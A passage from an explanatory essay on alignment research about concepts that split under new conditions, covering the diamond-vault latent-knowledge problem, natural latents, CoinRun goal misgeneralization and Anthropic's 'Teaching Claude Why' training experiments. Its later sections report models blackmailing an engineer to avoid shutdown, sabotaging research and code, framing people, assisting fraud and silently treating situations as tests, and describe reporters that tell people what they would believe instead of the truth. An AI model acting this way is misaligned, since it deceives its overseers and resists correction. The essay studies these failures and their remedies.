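| A category has many physical forms | Pain in a person and in a chimpanzee | A way to recognise the same thing in each form |
| Two theories have no direct link between their terms | Mass in Newton's and Einstein's physics | An understanding of both theories |
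| The model covers more of the environment | A language program learns about punctuation | A judgement about whether the addition matters to the goal |
| People change what a term covers | "Person" comes to include former slaves | Evidence from speech and behaviour |

The discovery of nuclei seems to belong in the first row, since "six protons" links carbon to the new physics. But this linking law does not determine whether carbon-14 counts, so even an easy case of reduction can include a choice about values. Pärnpuu accepts that most real cases combine several of these problems and that a unified theory may eventually cover them all.

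For changes in the environment, Pärnpuu suggests checking whether the old or the new model does better by the original measure of success. For example, a language program that aims to write as people do will do better with punctuation. The check is less useful for a machine that takes people to work by car to raise economic growth and then learns how large the universe is. Pärnpuu worries that one car journey will seem worthless on that scale. But a machine that strictly maximises growth would still prefer a small gain to none, so it would neglect the journey only if it ignored small effects or found something bigger to do.

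### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed a more practical version of unknown representation in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). A machine controls a vault that contains a diamond. Part of it, the predictor, takes a plan for operating the vault and predicts what the cameras will show. People could choose a plan by watching the predicted video, but a thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine even if the predictor's calculations represented the theft.

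The designers therefore train a second program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where people already know the answer. Two very different reporters could do well:

| What happens | Reporter that states what the model knows | Reporter that states what a human viewer would believe |
|---|---|---|
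| The diamond stays and the video shows it | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and the video shows an empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a convincing picture | No | Yes |

If people can label only the first two cases correctly, both reporters score perfectly in training. Their answers differ in the third case, where people most need help. Adding staged thefts to the training set would rule out a reporter that gets those thefts wrong, but not one that imitates a better-informed viewer and fails on a trick nobody has thought of.

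If the designers prefer the simpler reporter, they will select the wrong one if predicting a person's answer takes a shorter program than stating what the model knows. It might, because a reporter that states what the model knows may have to translate from a very large and unfamiliar model into human terms.

The problem is hardest when the predictor has no category for diamonds. It may describe the vault by the positions of atoms, or in terms that no physicist has used. The honest reporter then has to identify the diamond from a description that has no term for it, which AIXI-atomic could not do.

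### Whether the translation can be automatic

Ideally, a program would find the honest reporter without anyone having to study the predictor by hand. One argument against this starts with two requirements. The reporter must never output yes when the true answer is no, although it may output no when the true answer is yes. It must also output yes in at least one case that people can't label themselves.

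If a method always met both requirements, the designers could add the newly confirmed cases to its training set after each round and run it again. If 400 of 1,000 possible cases deserve a yes and people can recognise 10 of them, the method would find the rest in at most 390 rounds. The combined reporters would then give the right answer in all 1,000 cases, including any where people would have had to revise their idea of a diamond or a vault. But how people revise a concept depends on what they want it for, and the training set contained only factual answers. It is unclear where the information about what people want could have come from, which suggests that no such method exists.

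This argument assumes that however large the training set grows, someone can find another predictor whose calculations make the next step possible, so it does not prove impossibility. The assumption is least plausible when the question has no clear meaning, so the strange conclusion may only be a reason to reject the assumption.

A more direct reply is that the reporter can output "unclear" in ambiguous cases, such as when a machine takes the diamond apart and reassembles its atoms. A planner can then look for a plan under which the diamond is definitely in the vault, and nobody has to decide whether a reassembled diamond is the same one.

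Defenders of the argument respond that the reporter must understand people's purposes to know which cases are unclear. They describe an operation that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. Its organs look healthy, but its molecules are reversed too, so it can't live on any food on Earth and starves. An owner who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules would see nothing ambiguous about the dog's health. Moving or rotating the dog does it no harm, and nobody minds if a diamond becomes its mirror image. To flag only the mirror-image dog, the reporter seems to need some knowledge of what people want from dogs and diamonds.

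A very cautious reporter could avoid this by answering "unclear" after any unfamiliar transformation, but doing so would also rule out some harmless plans. That is acceptable if the goal is to guard one diamond and a familiar plan is available. It is a much bigger problem for a machine that has to turn the universe into diamond, since almost any way of doing that would be unfamiliar.

### When two models must share a concept

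Designers would have an easier search if they knew that any accurate model must contain the concept they wanted. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem says when this is guaranteed. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, and let Λ be a hidden variable in one agent's model. Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the observations are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
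- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

When two agents make the same predictions and both their variables satisfy mediation, redundancy is exactly the condition that guarantees the first agent's variable can be recovered from the second's.

Suppose a jeweller cuts two chips from a stone that is either diamond or glass. Either chip is enough to identify the material, and the scratches on one are unrelated to those on the other. The stone's material is then a natural latent. Now suppose another agent explains the chips with a different variable, Z, and one value of Z leaves diamond and glass equally likely. By mediation, the chips are independent given that value, so half the time one would be diamond and the other glass. That never happens, because both chips come from the same stone, so every possible value of Z must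 determine the material.

The guarantee does not cover whether the stone came from a mine or a laboratory if the chips look the same either way, because the second agent can explain everything about the chips without representing the stone's origin. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a buyer's goal of getting only mined diamonds would carry over to the second agent.

Real observations rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and notes which side came up more often in the first batch. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about that result. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias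 instead leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

These are averages, and most of the uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, for which it is close to a full bit. As with the merged category C, an agent that finds nearly fair coins the easiest to make could turn the rare failures into the usual case.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) studies shared concepts through how information is organised. In a review, *Condensation*, Abram Demski explains that Claude Shannon's information theory is about how to encode information when you have to encode all of it. Condensation also aims to save space, but according to *condensation and relevance*, it sorts the information so that a typical question requires only a small part of it. The jeweller might record a stone's material in one note, to consult for questions about hardness or price, and its scratches in another. According to *elementary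 condensation*, roughly, any two agents who organise the same data well enough will agree on its concepts.

Condensation assumes that agents start from the same given variables, the things they want to answer questions about. Natural latents require agents to divide the world into the same observations and make the same predictions about them. A common defence of these assumptions is that space and time already divide the world into neighbouring regions, so different agents have good reason to start from similar pieces. This is plausible for stones and gases, but less so for a concept such as consent, which has no obvious location.

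*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives conditions under which the internal state of a language model is a linear mixture of signals, each reflecting the probability of a single concept. The result assumes that hidden concepts generated the text, that the text nearly determines those concepts, and that the possible next words are varied enough to distinguish them. If these assumptions hold, a designer looking for "diamond" should expect to have to separate its signal from those of other concepts.

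*Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) points out that information theory can describe what information a representation keeps but not how its concepts combine. This matters for diamond because graphite is also made of carbon, and the two differ in how their atoms are bonded.

### From a shared concept to a shared goal

Knowing that two models share a concept is not enough to carry a goal from one to the other, because the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but does not provide it. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. If the second model labels diamond and glass as 0 and 1, a designer who mixes up the labels will build a machine that makes glass instead of diamond.

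The shared concept may also be too coarse to express what people now want. Suppose the jeweller starts measuring density and finds a stone made of carbon-14, about a sixth heavier than an ordinary diamond of the same size. The old concept is still recoverable, because either chip still shows that the stone is diamond. But either chip now also shows the stone's density, and the theorem has no bearing on whether density should affect its value.

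The machine can also destroy the conditions that led different models to share the concept of diamond. Suppose it earns a point for every stone that tests as diamond, and it learns to coat glass with a thin layer of diamond. Chips from the surface and the centre are now different materials, so neither is enough to tell what the whole stone is made of. Two models that classified every earlier stone alike may disagree about this one, and if the machine uses the model that counts it as diamond, it will keep making coated glass.

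## Trained models whose examples fit two concepts at once

The designers of the diamond machine could at least write down what they meant by diamond, but designers of real AI systems more often teach a goal by examples instead of defining it. Suppose someone trains a program to recognise happy people from labelled photographs. Every smiling face in the set has "HAPPY" printed across it, and every frowning face has "SAD". A program that looks at mouths and a program that reads the words will both label every photograph in the set correctly, but they will label a smiling face marked "SAD" differently.

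The label "happy" fitted two concepts that always occurred together in the training data, so nobody had to choose between them. When a customs code splits, officials can see the new categories and know that they have a decision to make. But a program comes to use one of the concepts during training, and its designers may not find out which until a case fits only one of them.

### Rewards with more than one continuation

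The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this problem model splintering. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe it as a change in conditions so large that once-valid definitions and concepts no longer hold. The proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, is to safely extend the concepts an agent learned in training to new environments.

In Armstrong's formal account, a model has a set of features, a set of environments that it covers, and probabilities that link the features. A refined model adds features or environments. A map q takes each new description back to an old one wherever the old model applies. A new reward R* continues the old reward R if

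R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every environment e that the old model could describe. This is de Blanc's U∘φ again, except that it leaves the reward open in environments the old model did not cover. Many different rewards can therefore continue the old one. The old reward has splintered if several natural continuations disagree about the new environments.

Suppose a factory handles only dark, smooth, red cubes and glowing, furry, blue eggs, and a sorting machine earns a point for each red object. If the machine also records shape, texture and glow, it could count cubes instead and get the same score. It could even use this formula, in which each word stands for 1 if the object has the feature and 0 if it does not:

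cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red

An ordinary red cube scores 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1, and an egg scores 0. The formula penalises redness, but this mistake can't be detected from the objects in the factory. If a dark, smooth, blue cube arrives, the formula gives it 2 points, while the original reward gives it none.

### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by trial and error to cross a level from left to right, avoiding enemies and obstacles. An agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

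Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it pursues a different goal from the one that earned its reward.

Even "the end of the level" covered two concepts. Each agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Rewarding the agents for coins had trained the actor to move right and the critic to give high estimates near the end wall. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept moving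 right all 114 times.

In another game, agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

Sometimes it is unclear whether the agent has made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training reward fits both lines and yellow things, so whether the agent was wrong depends on which the designers wanted.

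### How many exceptions are enough

The simplest fix is to include examples on which the two concepts give different answers. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines a "spurious ratio" r, the share of examples on which an unintended concept gives the same answer as the intended one. A set of N examples contains N(1 − r) that distinguish the two. With r at 0.98, a set of 100,000 has 2,000 such examples. It has none if r is 1, and collecting more examples of the same kind will not help.

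A few training examples that fit only one of the two concepts can change which one a model learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, their agents became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of each level learned to find it anywhere in a level. But in a maze where the reward was cheese near one corner, agents kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. The number of such examples needed seems to depend on how much easier the unintended concept is to learn.

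More recent work needed far fewer such examples. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, July '25*, a method called minimax regret training prevented goal misgeneralization when only 0.001 per cent of the training data distinguished the two goals. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in 100,000. An agent that misses it loses only 0.001 per cent of the total reward, so correcting the mistake would barely raise the average reward. Minimax regret training instead tries to reduce the agent's largest regret in any level. Regret is the difference between the most reward the agent could have earned in a level and what it did earn, so in that one level the regret is the whole reward.

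This still requires the one level and a correct reward on it. If the designers had written a reward for reaching the right-hand end when they meant the coin, training would have reinforced the wrong goal.

### Learning both concepts and asking

When the training data contain no exceptions, the missing information must come from outside those data. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) tested this case on images made of two parts that always matched in training, such as a handwritten digit joined to a picture of a car or truck. Several established methods for adapting a model to new data did no better than ordinary training. The paper's method trains models to agree on the labelled images and disagree on unlabelled ones, which pushes them to rely on different features.

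In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn add a step in which people choose. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which has to fit the labelled examples. It also penalises the heads for sharing information on unlabelled examples from the new situation, so that one head's answers there reveal little about another's. People then label a few of the new examples, and the designers keep the head that best matches those labels. Lee, Yao and Finn report substantially higher performance than earlier methods on highly ambiguous data.

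Suppose the new photographs combine smiles and printed words at random, with half of the faces smiling and half of the words being "HAPPY". The outputs of a head that classifies by mouth and a head that classifies by word are then independent, so the training favours this pair. One correct label for a smiling face marked "SAD" is enough to choose between them. With eight candidates, three well-chosen yes-or-no labels could be enough, because each can halve the list.

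The choice of unlabelled examples matters a good deal. If mouths and words still agree in 90 per cent of the new photographs, the two heads share about 0.53 bits of information out of a possible 1. The penalty may then push one head towards an irrelevant feature such as background colour. If mouths and words always agree, training on the new photographs does not teach the heads to separate them. The designers therefore need examples of the split before they can ask about it, which is difficult if the split depends on something nobody has yet discovered.

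Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. Their own agent then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward, and an algorithm called ACE proposed two candidate goals: reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person saw one image of success for each candidate and chose the coin. A "prudent" version skipped this question and maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. Every agent was then up against 50,000 levels with the coin in random places:

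| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Pursuing the goal that a person chose | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues stress that the agent received no reward information in the new levels. But the person chose the correct reward for it, even if that took only one bit of information. The prudent agent better shows what an agent can do without help. It tries to satisfy both readings, unlike an agent that acts only where they agree.

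The percentages do not show how much of the gain came from having the right goal, because the best agent had practised for 100,000 steps in the new levels and the standard agent had not practised there. The best agent's behaviour is more convincing. It turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent had gone past the coin and kept jumping against the wall. The algorithm belongs to Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, and the paper does not explain how the algorithm finds its candidates, so it is hard to judge whether it would find the right ones in a more complex game.

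### New situations, old concepts

These experiments change the situations a model meets, but not always its concepts. A CoinRun agent sees the same kind of picture before and after the coin moves, so it doesn't have to replace its description of the world, whereas de Blanc's robot had to when it found a fifth place in its corridor. The designers' concepts did not change either. From the start, they could tell the coin from the end of the level, and they rewarded the agent for reaching the coin.

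The experiments are therefore indirect evidence about ontological crises. When examples fit two concepts, a model can learn the one its designers did not intend, probably because it was easier to learn. But the experiments do not show how an agent would restate its goal after giving up the concepts in which it had learned that goal. DivDis and ACE come closer to showing this, because they produce distinctions that the original labels did not make.

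CoinRun also makes the remedy look easier than it may be elsewhere, because anyone can say that the coin was the point of the game. The designers of the diamond machine might not have decided how to treat carbon-14, so any answer they gave would be a new decision. Armstrong distinguishes between a definite preference that people have described in too little detail, where more feedback will supply the rest, and a preference that is itself undefined. In the second case asking people is not enough, and someone has to work out how to extend the preference.

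### Answers that a model has but does not give

Sometimes a model has the information people want but its output does not show it, which is the difficulty behind eliciting latent knowledge. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a simple case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. They asked it 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about the same as guessing.

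They traced the errors to an interaction inside the model. Features (patterns of internal activity) that respond to harmful intent combined with a feature linked to refusal to draw the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 per cent, so for most of the questions the model could still find the right answer when it was giving the wrong one.

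*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more general method. One copy of a language model describes the original model's internal activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so, and other methods supported this finding.

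This training uses no human answers, so it does not reward a description for matching what people already believe, which was the danger with the diamond vault's reporter. But it does not directly reward truth either, so the two copies could in principle use a word in an unusual sense, as long as the second copy could still decode it.

Neither experiment tests the hardest case, where the human label is wrong. Goel and colleagues knew the answers to all 129 questions, so they could tell that their intervention had worked. But someone who sees a convincing picture of a diamond that has been stolen would mark an honest report of the theft as an error. The need for such methods is still growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning,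 which leaves people less of that reasoning to read.

### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic ran into a version of the CoinRun problem when it trained Claude to behave well. Nearly all the safety training for its Claude 4 models used conversations without tools, so good conduct and ordinary chat went together in training. Researchers then tested the models in fictional dilemmas where they could act on their own, for example by sending emails, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

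Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of correcting this in *Teaching Claude Why*. In the first, they generated tens of thousands of situations similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. In the second, they added a prompt telling the model that wrote the responses to think about ethics and rules, then removed the prompt before training. The model still refused to misbehave, but more of its responses explained why. In the third, a user faced a dilemma and the model only gave advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

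| Training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | None | 22% |
| Refusals in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that more often gave reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on advice matched the best result from training on test-like situations, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Training on test-like situations reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in a separate set of automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like situations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

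One explanation is that a refusal without reasons fits many rules. A model that declines to blackmail an engineer may have learned to avoid harming people, or only to ignore compromising emails in stories about a shutdown. Giving reasons for the refusal excludes some of these rules, much as a statement of purpose helps someone translate a regulation. But the sets also differed in another way, because a model revised each advice response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent. The revision may have improved the responses in several ways, and Kutasov and colleagues accept that they cannot fully explain why their methods work.

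Documents about the constitution, combined with stories of AI systems behaving well, cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent, even though many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to the safety training, although the tools were not useful for the task. The models then improved faster on the tests. This resembles moving the coin in a few levels, because the examples of good conduct were no longer all plain chat.

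As with CoinRun, the situations changed but the concepts stayed the same. The researchers meant the same thing by "blackmail" and "sabotage" in training and in the tests. The results are good evidence that reasons can help a model apply a goal in unfamiliar circumstances, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the terms in those reasons split into separate concepts, as "transparency" split into clarity and faithfulness.

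Even for familiar concepts, success on these tests does not guarantee success elsewhere. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found four further kinds of misconduct in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* appeared, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment, not a measured result, and is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training generalize better than others.

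Training against tests does not always produce a narrow fix, either. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery, and tune each method on several tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several tests may have helped, as moving the coin did, because fewer unintended rules fit them all. But a new test for deception still relies on what researchers currently count as deception, so passing it does not show how a model would act if that concept split.
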